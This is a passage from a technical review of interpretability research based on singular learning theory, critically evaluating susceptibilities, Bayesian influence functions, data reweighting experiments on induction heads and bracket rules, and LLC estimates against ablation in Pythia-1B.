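PCA needs no labels for the heads or the tokens, and its results would give a researcher two leads. The tokens at one end of the second component often repeat an uncommon phrase, and the researcher could use the loadings to choose a few heads to investigate. In a medical abstract that Wang and Murfet coloured by score, the strongest values at that end fell on rare biological terms from their second appearance onwards. A careful reader might notice the repetition without having heard of induction heads.

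Two other steps helped the published analysis. Baker and colleagues sorted the extreme tokens into six categories, one of which was induction patterns, and analysed the layers separately. When Wang, Baker and colleagues combined both layers in one matrix, the second component mostly separated the first layer from the second. The circuit's heads still stood out within each layer, but they no longer had the opposite sign to all the other heads.

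In a different analysis, Baker and colleagues recovered only part of the circuit by applying PCA to each head's susceptibilities to whole datasets throughout training. One component separated the second-layer heads that predict common phrases from the others, and another gave the two induction heads large loadings of the same sign. Neither component grouped the induction heads with both previous-token heads. This is stronger evidence for the division within the second layer than for the discovery of a two-layer circuit.

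Even the clearer analysis does not show how the circuit works. It puts the previous-token and induction heads on the same side of a component but does not order them, so it does not identify which heads supply information to the others.

Comparisons with ablation are another reason for caution. For two heads and two datasets, Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's susceptibility and the change in its loss when they ablated the head. They take this as evidence that susceptibilities contain information that ablations do not. But if a negative susceptibility reliably meant that a head helps to predict a token, ablating the head should hurt that prediction, which would produce some correlation. Neither head belongs to the induction circuit, so the two methods might agree better there. In another comparison, susceptibilities had no consistent relationship with the direct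 effects of heads on the output scores.

The best candidate for an unaided discovery is what Wang, Baker and colleagues call the spacing fin. They used UMAP, a method for drawing many-dimensional data in two or three dimensions, to plot tokens with similar susceptibilities close together. Some space and newline tokens formed a fin projecting from the main body of the plot, arranged by how many such tokens came before them. The researchers infer that the network has some structure for counting spaces, possibly spread over many heads, but they cannot fully explain how it works.

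The fin depends on the training data. When Wang and Murfet trained a network on text with long runs of spaces collapsed, the fin lost its coherent shape. They trained another network on text in which they had replaced about half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50, and a similar fin appeared for brackets. Susceptibilities therefore respond to patterns that researchers add to or remove from the data, but these experiments do not identify the components that do the counting. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) have since applied susceptibilities to the larger Pythia-14M.

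### How one example influences another

Influence functions address a related question: how would giving more weight to one training example change the loss on another? The classical answer for a change in the weight of a training example is

$$-g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_{\text{train}}$$

where each $g$ is the gradient of an example's loss and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The inverse Hessian divides by the curvature in each direction. In a flat direction the curvature is zero, so the formula has no answer, and large networks have many such directions.

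*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) replaces the inverse with sampling near the trained parameters. The influence becomes minus the covariance between the two examples' losses:

$$-\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_{\text{test}},\ \ell_{\text{train}})$$

A direction contributes to the influence if moving the parameters along it changes both losses together. Suppose both losses have a slope of 1 along a direction of curvature $\mu$. The sampler's draws have variance $1/(n\beta\mu+\gamma)$, so the direction contributes $-1/(n\beta\mu+\gamma)$. When $\mu$ is large, this is the classical value divided by $n\beta$. When $\mu=0$, the localisation strength $\gamma$ keeps it finite.

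Baker and colleagues point out that a Bayesian influence is a kind of susceptibility in which the loss on a test example replaces a head's loss. It can therefore relate two passages of text but does not identify the heads that connect them. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* reports that the method matches the best classical methods and that its compute scales better with model size. Agreement with a known circuit would need a separate test, because these results only show agreement with other estimates of influence.

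*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) argues that an example's influence changes during training and peaks at the transitions between stages. This could be tested on the induction circuit, where the influence of one repeated phrase on another should peak as the induction heads form. A convincing test would also include unrelated pairs of examples, since any period of rapid learning might raise many influences at once.

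### Reweighting text to control the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet go beyond correlations by changing the data and observing what forms. They start from the linear relation

$$d\mu = \chi\,dh$$

where $dh$ lists small changes in the weight of each token and $d\mu$ lists the resulting changes in the average $\phi_C$ of each head, ignoring factors of $n\beta$. To bring about a desired $d\mu$, they reverse the relation with a pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest suitable change in the data:

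$$dh = \chi^{+}\,d\mu$$

If the desired change follows the head loadings of one principal component, the answer is to reweight the tokens by their scores on that component.

They applied this to the second component, using susceptibilities from a fully trained network. During retraining, they multiplied the loss on tokens with strong induction scores by 0, 1, 2 or 4. Tokens on the word-ending side kept a weight of 1, and tokens in between received intermediate weights. They trained 16 networks, four seeds for each setting.

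| Weight on strong induction tokens | Induction heads | Variance from second component, one seed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none form | 0.98% |
| 1 | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Form earlier, with stronger prefix-matching | 2.88% |
| 4 | Form earlier, with stronger prefix-matching; often three | 2.16% |

The previous-token scores changed similarly. With a weight of 0, the susceptibility to induction patterns was about a tenth of its baseline size. With weights of 2 and 4, it rose sooner but ended only slightly higher. Wang and Murfet report the head scores as curves and do not estimate how many steps earlier the circuit formed.

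This is stronger evidence than a match in timing because the researchers changed the data and both the circuit and the susceptibility changed with it. The networks shared a learning-rate schedule, so a schedule that happened to affect both at the same step could not explain these differences. The networks with a weight of 1 also control for the shortened dataset, which all 16 networks trained on for several passes in about 20,000 steps.

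But the result is less surprising than it might seem from the mathematics. Removing the loss on repeated phrases removes most of the reward for predicting them, so one would expect a network to form fewer induction heads. A researcher who already knew about induction could select repeated phrases without using susceptibilities. To show that susceptibilities add something, one could compare reweighting by the second component with reweighting by this simpler rule, keeping the number of reweighted tokens and their total weight the same. One could also compare it with random reweighting of the same size. Wang and Murfet report neither comparison.

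The experiment tests the direction of the predicted effect more than the equation. The weights of 0 and 4 are large changes, while the equation applies to infinitesimal ones, and the researchers reweighted only one end of the component. The equation also describes how averages near a trained network respond, so it does not directly predict when a circuit will form in a network trained from scratch.

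The intervention affected more than induction. When the weight was 0, susceptibilities to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets also changed somewhat. On the original text, the baseline network had the lowest loss and the network with a weight of 0 had the highest.

Computing enough susceptibilities for the experiment took about 500 times the compute needed to train the small network. The method also started with a network that already had the induction circuit, so no one could have used it to predict that the circuit was about to form the first time.

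These 16 networks would be a good test of the whole-network LLC. If the earlier fall and rise in the LLC curve reflect the induction circuit, both should happen sooner in networks where the circuit forms sooner, and at least one should weaken or disappear in networks where the circuit barely forms. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities and head scores but did not report LLC curves for these networks.

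### Using the LLC to choose between two bracket rules

Their second experiment uses the LLC itself. Small transformers learn to classify sequences of up to 40 brackets as correctly nested or not. The training data omit sequences such as `))((`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not correctly nested. A network can therefore classify every training sequence correctly either by checking the nesting (the Nested rule) or just by comparing the counts (the Equal-Count rule).

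A network's score on the omitted sequences shows which rule it has learned. A network using Nested rejects them and scores close to 100%, while one using Equal-Count accepts them and scores close to 0%. Li and colleagues had previously found that some networks trained on these data learn Nested and others learn Equal-Count.

Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so according to the free-energy formula the posterior should favour the one with the lower LLC. Adding sequences that raise the LLC of one rule should then make the other more common, provided that SGD behaves enough like a Bayesian learner, which Wang and Murfet acknowledge is a hypothesis.

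They measured the susceptibility of whole networks to 1,024 training sequences. They then compared the three networks with the highest scores on the omitted sequences with the three with the lowest, looking for sequences whose average susceptibility differed most between the groups. Two types stood out:

- "Almost nested" sequences are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. The researchers expected them to raise the LLC of Nested.
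- "Almost equal" sequences have two more brackets of one kind than the other, and closing brackets are ahead for at least as much of the sequence as opening ones. The researchers expected them to raise the LLC of Equal-Count.

Both rules reject examples of both types, so adding these examples does not directly favor either rule. Wang and Murfet generated thousands of new examples of each type and used them to replace some of the incorrectly nested sequences in the training data. They estimated LLCs on each dataset for 15 existing networks, then trained 100 new networks per dataset, using 10 seeds and 10 data orders.

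| Training data | Change in estimated LLC | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (baseline) | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | Rises for Nested; hardly changes for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" | Falls for both, much more for Nested | 0.497 |

With extra "almost nested" sequences, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count, as predicted. The other dataset moved the networks towards Nested, also as intended, but the effect was weaker. If the 100 runs in each group were independent, the increase from 0.310 to 0.497 would be at least 2.7 standard errors. The runs share seeds and data orders, so the real uncertainty may be larger.

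The two datasets partly control for each other. Both replace random incorrect sequences with repeated copies of near misses, but they move the results in opposite directions, which repetition or a loss of variety alone would not easily explain.

However, the estimated LLC contradicted one of the predictions. The "almost equal" sequences were predicted to raise it for Equal-Count, but it fell for both rules. It fell further for Nested, so the difference between the rules still changed in the predicted direction. Wang and Murfet suggest that the linear approximation may have failed because the change in the data was large.

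Susceptibility may also be a poor predictor of the LLC. When the data change, the estimated LLC changes because the sampler visits different parameter settings and because it records a different loss. The susceptibility accounts only for the first effect. The two effects can have opposite signs, even when the data change only slightly.

With the sampler settings for this task, $n\beta=100$ and $\gamma=500$, if adding a sequence increases the curvature of a quadratic valley from 1 to 1.1, the draws move closer to the minimum. The original loss then rises by 0.000820 on average instead of 0.000833, so the susceptibility is negative. But the estimated LLC on the new data rises from 0.083 to 0.090, because the new loss is steeper. Choosing sequences with high susceptibility would therefore lower the estimated LLC in this example. A real network may behave differently, but the missing term is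 another possible reason for the failed prediction. It also means that the successful prediction for "almost nested" sequences does not yet establish that the method can reliably predict changes in the LLC.

A simpler explanation for the retraining results is that the new sequences make one rule easier to learn than the other. An "almost nested" sequence breaks the nesting rule only in its last two brackets, so a network that checks nesting gets little evidence that the sequence is wrong. In many "almost equal" sequences, the running count of closing brackets exceeds that of opening brackets for a long stretch, which a nesting check can easily detect, while the final counts differ by only two. Someone who understood both rules might have chosen the same sequences without measuring an LLC.

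This explanation may be compatible with the Bayesian one, since a rule that is easier to learn from the data might also have a lower LLC. To tell them apart, researchers could look for two datasets where both rules are equally quick to learn but the difference between their LLCs changes. If the proportion of networks using each rule still followed the LLC, that would favour the Bayesian explanation. As a further control, researchers could add the same number of copied near misses, but choose ones with similar susceptibilities for both rules. This should leave the proportion roughly unchanged.

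## Bracket matching in Pythia-1B

Pythia-1B learned to match brackets as a by-product of predicting ordinary text and code. It has over 300 times as many parameters as the two-layer language model used to study induction heads. Ji and colleagues identified the components it uses to match brackets, then compared the effects of ablating them with the geometry of the loss throughout training. They describe this as the first such test in a pretrained language model with an independently identified circuit.

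### A partly learned skill

In a correctly nested string such as `( [ ] ( ) )`, each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. A simple program can track the open brackets in a list called a stack. It adds each opening bracket to the end of the list and removes the last one when that bracket closes. The stack has an exact value at every position, so the researchers knew which quantities to look for inside the model, such as the nesting depth or the distance back to the most recent open bracket.

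The main test strings use four types of bracket, nested up to 16 deep. The score covers only the 5,475 positions where the next token is a closing bracket, and the finished model predicted the right one at 59.5% of them. This understates how well the model matches brackets, because another opening bracket would also have been legal at 89% of these positions, and opening brackets make up 77% of the errors. Among the four closing brackets alone, the model ranked the right one first at 86% of positions.

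They also looked for the circuit with a second measure, the contrast: the model's score for the correct closing bracket minus its score for a randomly chosen wrong one. The contrast does not depend on how highly the model scores opening brackets.

### Twenty-six components in five stages

Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, which makes 144 components. Ji and colleagues ablated each one in turn. They also started from an ablated model and restored components one at a time until the model recovered 80% of the normal contrast. They then used attention patterns, linear probes and path patching to work out what the candidate components do.

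| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current token | MLP of layer 0; all eight heads of layer 0 |
| Update the stack | MLPs of layers 1 to 5; heads 1:1, 2:1 and 2:5 |
| Read the type of the last open bracket | Heads 7:2, 7:4, 7:5, 9:4 and 14:1 |
| Turn that type into a closing bracket | MLP of layer 11 |
| Shape the final prediction | MLPs of layers 13, 14 and 15 |

To test this account on new strings, they fitted a 24-dimensional subspace that encodes which bracket type is at each position in the stack. Removing it from the outputs of the eight stack-updating components cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. A three-dimensional subspace distinguishes the four closing brackets, and removing it from the components that write the answer cut accuracy to 39.3%.

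The account leaves about a quarter of the model's contrast unexplained. When the researchers kept only the parts of the outputs that encode tokens, stack contents, position and the answer, the model retained 76% of its contrast. The boundary of the circuit is also somewhat arbitrary, because some components outside it contribute to the task. Seven of the 11 heads covered by the test of the answer subspace are not among the circuit's 26 components.

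The three late MLPs make the model less accurate. Removing the answer subspace from any one of them raises accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points. The geometric measure cannot be negative, so the researchers compared it with the size of an ablation's effect, whether helpful or harmful. They measured that size as the divergence between the model's predictions with and without the component.

### Keeping the draws where predictions survive

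To measure the geometry, Ji and colleagues moved the weights of one component at a time and measured how far the model's predictions diverged from the checkpoint's. They expressed each displacement as a fraction of the typical weight size in its matrix. They counted a draw only if the average divergence stayed below 0.02 nats, the loss changed by less than 0.1 nats, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points, and no matrix moved by more than half its typical weight size. The draw also had to meet these limits at half and a quarter of the displacement.

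They drew 128 random directions for each component and moved both ways along each. With a sampling radius $r$ of 0.025, or 2.5% of a typical weight, all the draws stayed inside the permitted region for 99.96% of component-checkpoint pairs. At a radius of 0.2, this was true for 52% of pairs.

Because moving both ways cancels the odd powers of $r$, the average divergence for a small radius is approximately

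$$\bar K(r) = A r^2 + B r^4$$

$A$ is half the Fisher trace, and $B$, the quartic coefficient, measures how the loss departs from a parabola. Halving the radius divides the first term by 4 and the second by 16. Subtracting $4\bar K(r/2)$ from $\bar K(r)$ therefore cancels the quadratic term and leaves $\frac34Br^4$, from which they calculated $B$.

Inside the region, the curvature term accounts for almost all of the average divergence. The two differed by a median of 0.04% at a radius of 0.025 and 0.65% at a radius of 0.1.

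They also calculated the curvature spectrum of all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints. This let them evaluate the formula for a quadratic loss at any temperature without drawing samples. At $\tau r^2 = 10^6$, the formula approximately counts the directions with curvature above one millionth. They call this the large-temperature count, where "temperature" refers to the inverse temperature $\tau$. Their figures imply a value of roughly 2,000 for a typical head in the finished model, compared with a maximum of about a million, which is half the head's 2.1 million parameters.

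This count is not the LLC either, because it does not level off as $\tau r^2$ rises. A tenfold increase in $\tau r^2$ multiplied the count by about 4 near $10^6$ and by 8.4 between $10^7$ and $10^8$. The smallest measured curvatures were around a billionth, too small to affect an estimate at a practical temperature.

The forum post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises this problem in general terms. The formulas of singular learning theory become exact as the amount of data approaches infinity, but the post argues that for a model with very many parameters, their error on any finite amount of data could be enormous. The missing plateau in Pythia-1B is consistent with that argument but does not show how large the error is.

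### Why SGLD chains leave the region

The SGLD estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced has no such region built in. To see how far its chains travel, Ji and colleagues ran it on five components and on the whole model at four checkpoints, with two chains for each combination.

| Sampler settings | Median displacement, in typical weights | Chains ending inside the region | Whole-model loss (undisturbed: 1.38) |
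|---|---|---|---|
| $n\beta=1.77$, very weak localisation | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| $n\beta=636$, $\gamma=100$, step size $10^{-5}$ | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| $n\beta=636$, $\gamma=100$, step size $10^{-4}$ | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| $\gamma=10^6$, step size $10^{-7}$ | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

The chains leave because every step adds noise to every weight. After $s$ steps of size $\eta$, the noise alone has moved each weight by about $\sqrt{\eta s}$. With the settings in the top row, 160 steps move each weight in a head by about 0.06, more than twice the size of a typical weight. A localisation strength of 100 does not help much, because it permits a standard deviation of 0.1. Reducing that to 5% of the size of a typical weight would take a strength of about 700,000, at which the draws hardly depend on the loss.

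In the top row, the disturbed model's loss is about 10.8, the same as guessing uniformly among its 50,304 tokens. With $n\beta=636$ and the smaller step size, the loss falls below its starting value because the chain trains the model on the test strings. The loss has plenty of room to fall, since the model can reduce it just by predicting fewer opening brackets. At $n\beta=636$ and at a still higher setting, the estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 combinations. Measuring divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions would prevent negative values, but the noise would still carry the chain out of the region.

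An estimate from outside the region can still vary smoothly during training. If the draws ruin the model at every checkpoint, their average loss is about the same each time. The estimate is then $n\beta$ times the difference between a constant and the checkpoint's loss, so it rises whenever that loss falls. In a sweep of all 154 checkpoints with the weakly localised settings, the whole-model estimate correlated at 0.99 with the negative of the loss. Most of this correlation comes from early training. From step 2,000 onwards, assuming a constant loss for the draws explains only 18% of the variation in the estimate on strings with two bracket types and 49% on strings with four.

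If a circuit were forming, we would also expect the estimate to rise as the loss falls. Researchers who estimate LLCs in small models could rule out a problem with their sampling chains by recording how much the draws change the model's predictions. The Pythia-1B results do not show that chains in smaller models have the same problem.

For single components, the SGLD estimate follows the quartic coefficient over training (rank correlation 0.50 after adjusting for the Fisher trace) but not the Fisher trace itself (−0.07). It also follows the rise in a linear probe's accuracy at recovering the distance to the last open bracket (adjusted correlation 0.46). But changes in the estimate and in probe accuracy between neighbouring checkpoints are almost unrelated (0.02), so the correlation reflects slow trends and does not show that the two change at the same time.

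All these chains used plain SGLD. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) estimated LLCs for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters using preconditioned SGLD, the kind of sampler that did best in Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark. Ji and colleagues do not report testing preconditioned SGLD, so it is unknown whether the earlier Pythia estimates also came from outside the region.

### Ranking components in the finished model

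For their comparison at the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues replaced SGLD with a Metropolis sampler, which can reject a move that raises the divergence too much. They used a radius of 0.1 and an inverse temperature of 1,000. The estimated LLC ranked the 144 components similarly to ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean an identical order. Each MLP has 16 times as many parameters as a head, and this difference alone could produce a correlation, but the rankings also correlated among the 128 heads (0.51) and among the 16 MLPs (0.80).

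This is good evidence that geometry and ablation pick out similar components, but weak evidence for the LLC in particular. At these settings the estimate for a typical head is about 0.5, which is what a single fully constrained direction would contribute. Nearly every direction contributes in proportion to its curvature, so the estimates rank the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace does (correlation 0.997).

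### Changes during training

Ji and colleagues then asked whether a component's geometry changes when its ablation effect does. For each component, they correlated the changes in the two measures between neighbouring checkpoints, after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. For the Fisher trace, the median correlation was 0.51, and 97% of components had a positive correlation. In the 33 components they measured again on new strings, the median was 0.55 on both the original and the new strings.

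To find out how much of this is specific to each component, they also paired each component's geometry with the ablation effects of other components. The gain Fisher in the table measures how sharply the predictions change when a component's whole output is scaled slightly up or down.

| Geometric quantity | Own ablation effect | Median effect across all components | Effect of a random other component |
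|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Large-temperature count | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

A component's Fisher trace follows the median component's ablation effect about as well as it follows that component's own, so much of the match is a trend across the whole model. But the median curve is smoother than any single component's, which makes it easier to correlate with. The Fisher trace matches its own component's effect noticeably better than it matches a random other component's, and for 82% of components the match with their own effect is closer than the match with the typical other component's.

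The components share a trend partly because each one's curvature depends on the rest of the network. The researchers built hybrid models from two checkpoints, choosing separately which checkpoint supplied a component's own weights, the weights before it and the remaining weights (mostly after it). On average, 44% of the change in the Fisher trace came from the remaining weights, 35% from the weights before the component and 21% from the component's own weights. Late in training, changes to the components' own weights would have lowered their Fisher traces, but changes earlier in the network raised them. A change in one component's geometry is therefore poor evidence that the component itself changed. Ablation effects have the same weakness because they also depend on how the rest of the network uses the component's output.

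The gain Fisher matches ablation almost perfectly, but the two are nearly the same experiment. Zero-ablation scales the output to zero, and the gain Fisher measures the effect of changing the output by a tiny fraction. Their agreement shows that small and complete removals affect the predictions in similar ways. This comparison does not involve an LLC. The Fisher trace has almost no association with ablation after adjusting for the gain Fisher (0.07).

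The saved checkpoints also limit what these figures can show about circuit formation. On strings with two bracket types, the linear probe for the distance to the last open bracket explained 3% of the variation at initialisation, 56% at step 2,000 and 68% at the end. Most of the increase happened by step 2,000, but after step 512 the public checkpoints are about 1,000 steps apart. Ji and colleagues also left the checkpoints at steps 512 and 2,000 out of their statistics because they had used them to choose settings. Of the 153 intervals between public checkpoints, 141 come after step 2,000. The correlations mostly describe how a circuit changes after its main variable has appeared, and provide little evidence about whether geometry would have signalled that appearance.

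### Growth that the count does not register

The large-temperature count is more specific to each component than the Fisher trace, but its changes track ablation effects less closely inside the known circuit than outside it. The median correlation is 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit and only 0.09 for the 26 inside it. This difference appears within both heads and MLPs, so the mix of the two types does not explain it.

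Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component gains influence along directions that the data already constrain. Their example is a model with one parameter $\theta$, trained to the value 1, and a noisy output with mean $s\theta$. Its LLC is $1/2$ however large $s$ is, but ablating $\theta$ by setting it to zero has an effect of $s^2/2$. If $s$ grows from 1 to 10 during training, the ablation effect and the Fisher trace grow a hundredfold, while the number of constrained directions remains one. The volume law already allowed the LLC and the ablation effect to disagree in this way, and the bracket circuit may be an example in a real language model.

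The explanation fits the Fisher trace, whose changes correlate with ablation effects at 0.56 in the circuit components. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.09 for the count, because the researchers adjusted only the count's correlations for changes in the trace. The count therefore adds little to the trace inside the circuit, but how closely the count alone would follow ablation effects is unknown. The seven answer-writing heads outside the 26 components also make the comparison less clear. Since the curvature spectra are already available, a more direct test would check whether the curvature that a circuit component gains lies in directions that were above the threshold beforehand.

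### Eight heads that cover for one another

The eight heads in layer 0 are a natural place to test for redundancy. For much of training, removing any one of them has little effect, but removing all eight does a lot of damage.

| Step | Fall in contrast, all eight removed | Sum of falls, one removed at a time | Joint estimated LLC | Sum of single estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
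| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 | 1.80 | 1.84 |
| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 | 3.90 | 4.14 |

The sum of the heads' separate Fisher traces does not reveal their joint role. Changes in this sum follow the sum of the separate ablation effects (0.71) but not the effect of removing all eight together (0.03), as Ji and colleagues had predicted for a redundant group.

When the weights of all eight heads were sampled together, the joint estimate at the final checkpoint was 5.8% below the sum of the separate estimates, in the direction that a quadratic loss implies. Joint sampling ought to help capture the heads' redundancy, but the gap did not follow it. The gap was only about 2% at step 32,000, when the heads were most redundant, and was largest at the final checkpoint, when their separate effects nearly added up to their joint effect. The temperature probably explains this mismatch, because at these settings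 the estimate is close to a multiple of the Fisher trace, and a group's trace always equals the sum of its members' traces. A joint estimate at a much higher $\tau r^2$ would be a better test.

The joint effect depends on the kind of ablation. In a separate batch of synthetic strings, setting all eight outputs to zero lowered the contrast by 1.78, but replacing them with their average at each position lowered it by only 0.14. Most of the effect of zero-ablation on these strings therefore comes from removing a fixed contribution at each position, not information about the particular brackets.

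### Pairs of components

Two components can also interact in a way that can't be detected from either one's curvature. Suppose their strengths are $a$ and $b$, and the model's scores contain a term $\kappa ab$. At $a=b=0$, each component's curvature is the same for every $\kappa$, because changing either strength alone leaves the term at zero. Ji and colleagues define an interaction curvature that isolates such terms. In their worked example, the interaction curvature equals $\kappa^2$, and the extra effect of removing both components grows with it.

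They measured 43 pairs from the circuit and 43 control pairs with matching component types and distances between layers. For each pair, they compared the interaction curvature over training with the part of the joint ablation effect that the separate effects do not explain. After adjusting for ordinary curvature, the median correlation was between 0.14 and 0.16 on three new batches of strings, against about 0.05 for the controls.

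This is the study's only evidence that geometry beyond curvature correlates positively with a causal effect, and the correlation is weak. At 0.16, it accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the ranks. The 43 pairs are also far from independent, since 28 of them come from the same eight heads in layer 0. The result does not depend on any single component, because the median stayed at 0.10 or above whichever component's pairs the researchers dropped.

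### Ordinary text and other units

On brackets in ordinary contexts, the correlation between the estimated LLC and the effect of ablation at the final checkpoint fell from 0.64 to 0.16. Among the heads alone it was slightly negative. Ji and colleagues point out that they had not identified the circuit on such text, but this does not explain the fall, because the correlation does not depend on the circuit. It covers all 144 components, with both measurements taken on the same text. The severity of full ablation does not explain the fall either, since removing just 1% of each component's output gave a correlation of only 0.19. The natural sample had only 177 closing brackets, so a larger one would be a useful check.

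The correlation also depends on the units. When the researchers moved every weight by a similar absolute amount, instead of in proportion to the typical weight in its matrix, the correlation rose to 0.86 on the synthetic strings and 0.56 on ordinary text. This changed the overall size of the displacements as well as the units. The true LLC would be the same in either units, so this sensitivity is another sign that the estimates measure curvature at a particular scale.

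Even the direction in which the Fisher trace changes during training depends on the units. When the researchers measured displacements relative to the final weights, half the Fisher trace of head 0:0 fell from 0.167 at initialisation to 0.054 at the end. When they measured displacements relative to the weights at each checkpoint, it rose from 0.010 to 0.054, because the weights had grown. The trace rose in these units for six of the seven components they measured both ways. They report the main results relative to the final weights, so that a given displacement means the same change in the weights throughout training.

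The comparison covers one training run of one model on one synthetic task, and no one appears to have independently replicated it or published a response yet. The Fisher trace and the ablation effects share a trend, but without a second run in which the circuit forms earlier or later, that trend could come from the training schedule as easily as from the circuit.

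## Whether simpler measures detect the same events

In Pythia-1B, the LLC estimates ranked components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, so at those sampler settings they gave almost no information beyond that measure of curvature. It is also unclear whether LLC estimates in the smaller networks add anything to other simple measures. The weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared parameters, takes almost no compute. The Hessian trace, the rank of the weight matrices, the compressibility of the weights and the number of features take more, but none of them requires singular learning theory.

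### Two settings that compute the same function

Consider a model whose output is the product of two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and suppose the correct output is 1. The loss is

$$L=(ab-1)^2$$

The product is 1 at $(1, 1)$ and at $(10, 0.1)$, so the model computes the same function at both points. Changing $a$ by $u$ and $b$ by $v$ changes the product by about $bu+av$. The loss therefore constrains one direction, with curvature $2(a^2+b^2)$, and leaves the other free.

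| | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| LLC | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Hessian trace | 4 | about 200 |
| Squared weight norm | 2 | about 100 |
| Estimated LLC at $n\beta=30$, $\gamma=200$ | 0.19 | 0.48 |

The LLC is the same at $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ because multiplying $a$ by 10 and dividing $b$ by 10 preserves both the loss and the area of any region. The rescaling turns a small disc around the first point into a long ellipse around the second, but the exponent in the volume law doesn't depend on the shape of the neighbourhood. Cullen and colleagues prove that the LLC is unchanged under a very general class of such reparametrisations. Curvature and weight norm can change under them.

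However, the estimated LLC need not be invariant to the rescaling either, because the localising term penalises raw distance from the checkpoint, which the rescaling changes. The last row of the table gives the quadratic formula's values for the two points at the settings Wang and colleagues used for the two-layer language model. One estimate is about two and a half times the other. With a localisation strength of 5 and long enough chains, the estimates would be about 0.48 and 0.50, so the invariance mostly returns when the localisation is weak.

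This matters for grokking because weight decay pulls a model that starts at $(10, 0.1)$ along the valley towards $(1, 1)$, where the norm is smallest. The weight norm, the Hessian trace and the estimated LLC at the stronger localisation all fall, although the function and the LLC stay the same. Without weight decay, gradient descent with very small steps keeps $a^2-b^2$ constant, so it would not move the model from one point to the other.

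Measuring each displacement as a fraction of the parameter's size also repairs the Hessian trace in this example. The loss is then approximately $(s+t)^2$ at both points, where $s$ and $t$ are the fractional changes, so the trace is 4 at both. But Cullen and colleagues note that such repairs tend to handle only some kinds of rescaling, such as rescaling whole layers. In their own network, one can rescale a single neuron's weights without changing the function. Dividing by the typical weight in each matrix would barely correct for this, because one neuron out of 1,024 hardly affects the typical weight.

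Among the simple measures, the rank of the Hessian comes closest to the LLC in principle. It counts the directions with nonzero curvature, and Wang and colleagues point out that half this number is a lower bound on the LLC. In the example above, the rank is 1 at both points and the bound is exact. For $L=u^2+v^4$, the bound is $1/2$ but the LLC is $3/4$. In a real network, the Hessian's rank is hard to measure because there may be no clear gap between small curvatures and zero.

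### Weight norm and grokking

Readers of the forum post that plotted a grokking network's estimated LLC against its test loss discussed whether weight norm would work as well. One reader trained almost the same network, using full batches and half of the number pairs to make grokking faster and more consistent. In a few runs, the weight norm gave nearly the same curve as the estimated LLC. Someone who replied had reproduced the result and conceded that the two quantities measure essentially the same thing in this setup.

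The discussion also included reasons to expect the LLC and the weight norm to differ elsewhere. In the free-energy formula, the LLC multiplies $\log n$, while the weight norm enters only through the prior, in a term that does not grow with $n$. No general theory links the two. A commenter gave a counterexample from the in-context regression transformer, where the estimated LLC falls in late stages of training while the weight norm rises.

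The counterexample shows that the two measures can diverge, but it doesn't show which detects circuits better, because nobody has identified the regression network's circuit. This comparison gives no reason to prefer the LLC for grokking, where the circuit is known. The reader who ran the comparison suggested that training such a small network involves so few distinct events that many measures would track it equally well.

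Another commenter recalled that regularisation seems to be enough to explain the training dynamics of grokking, without singular learning theory. This fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that weight decay removes the memorised solution. On this account, the penalty lowers the weight norm directly, and the estimated LLC falls as a result.

Regularisation cannot explain every fall in the LLC estimate, since the estimate also fell in list sorting without weight decay. Even if another theory explains an event better, the LLC could still detect that event reliably. But to justify the extra compute, the LLC would have to detect something in grokking that the weight norm does not.

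### Where the Hessian trace and the LLC separate

Cullen and colleagues compared the estimated LLC with the Hessian trace in their 100 grokking runs. They estimated the trace with Hutchinson's method, which averages $v^\top Hv$ over random vectors $v$, where $H$ is the Hessian. Software can compute $Hv$ without constructing the full matrix.

Both curves peak before the network generalises and then fall. They stay close until the end of grokking, when the training and validation accuracies have levelled off. After that, the estimated LLC continues down to a plateau while the trace starts to rise. The trace therefore detected the onset of generalisation about as well as the LLC did.

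Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay continues to simplify the network's internal representation after grokking, while the directions it still uses become steeper. This is plausible, but they plotted no measure of the Fourier circuit alongside the two curves, and the separation between the curves does not match any independently known change in the circuit. One could count the network's frequencies and distinct neurons over the same period. If these counts kept falling while the trace rose, the LLC estimate would have detected a simplification that the trace missed.

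Even then, the separation need not involve the higher-order degeneracy that distinguishes the LLC from curvature. Suppose a quadratic loss has two directions, and the sampler gives a direction with curvature 1 half its full weight.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of steep direction | 10 | 20 |
| Curvature of shallow direction | 1 | 0.1 |
| Hessian trace | 11 | 20.1 |
| Estimated LLC | 0.70 | 0.52 |
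| LLC | 1 | 1 |

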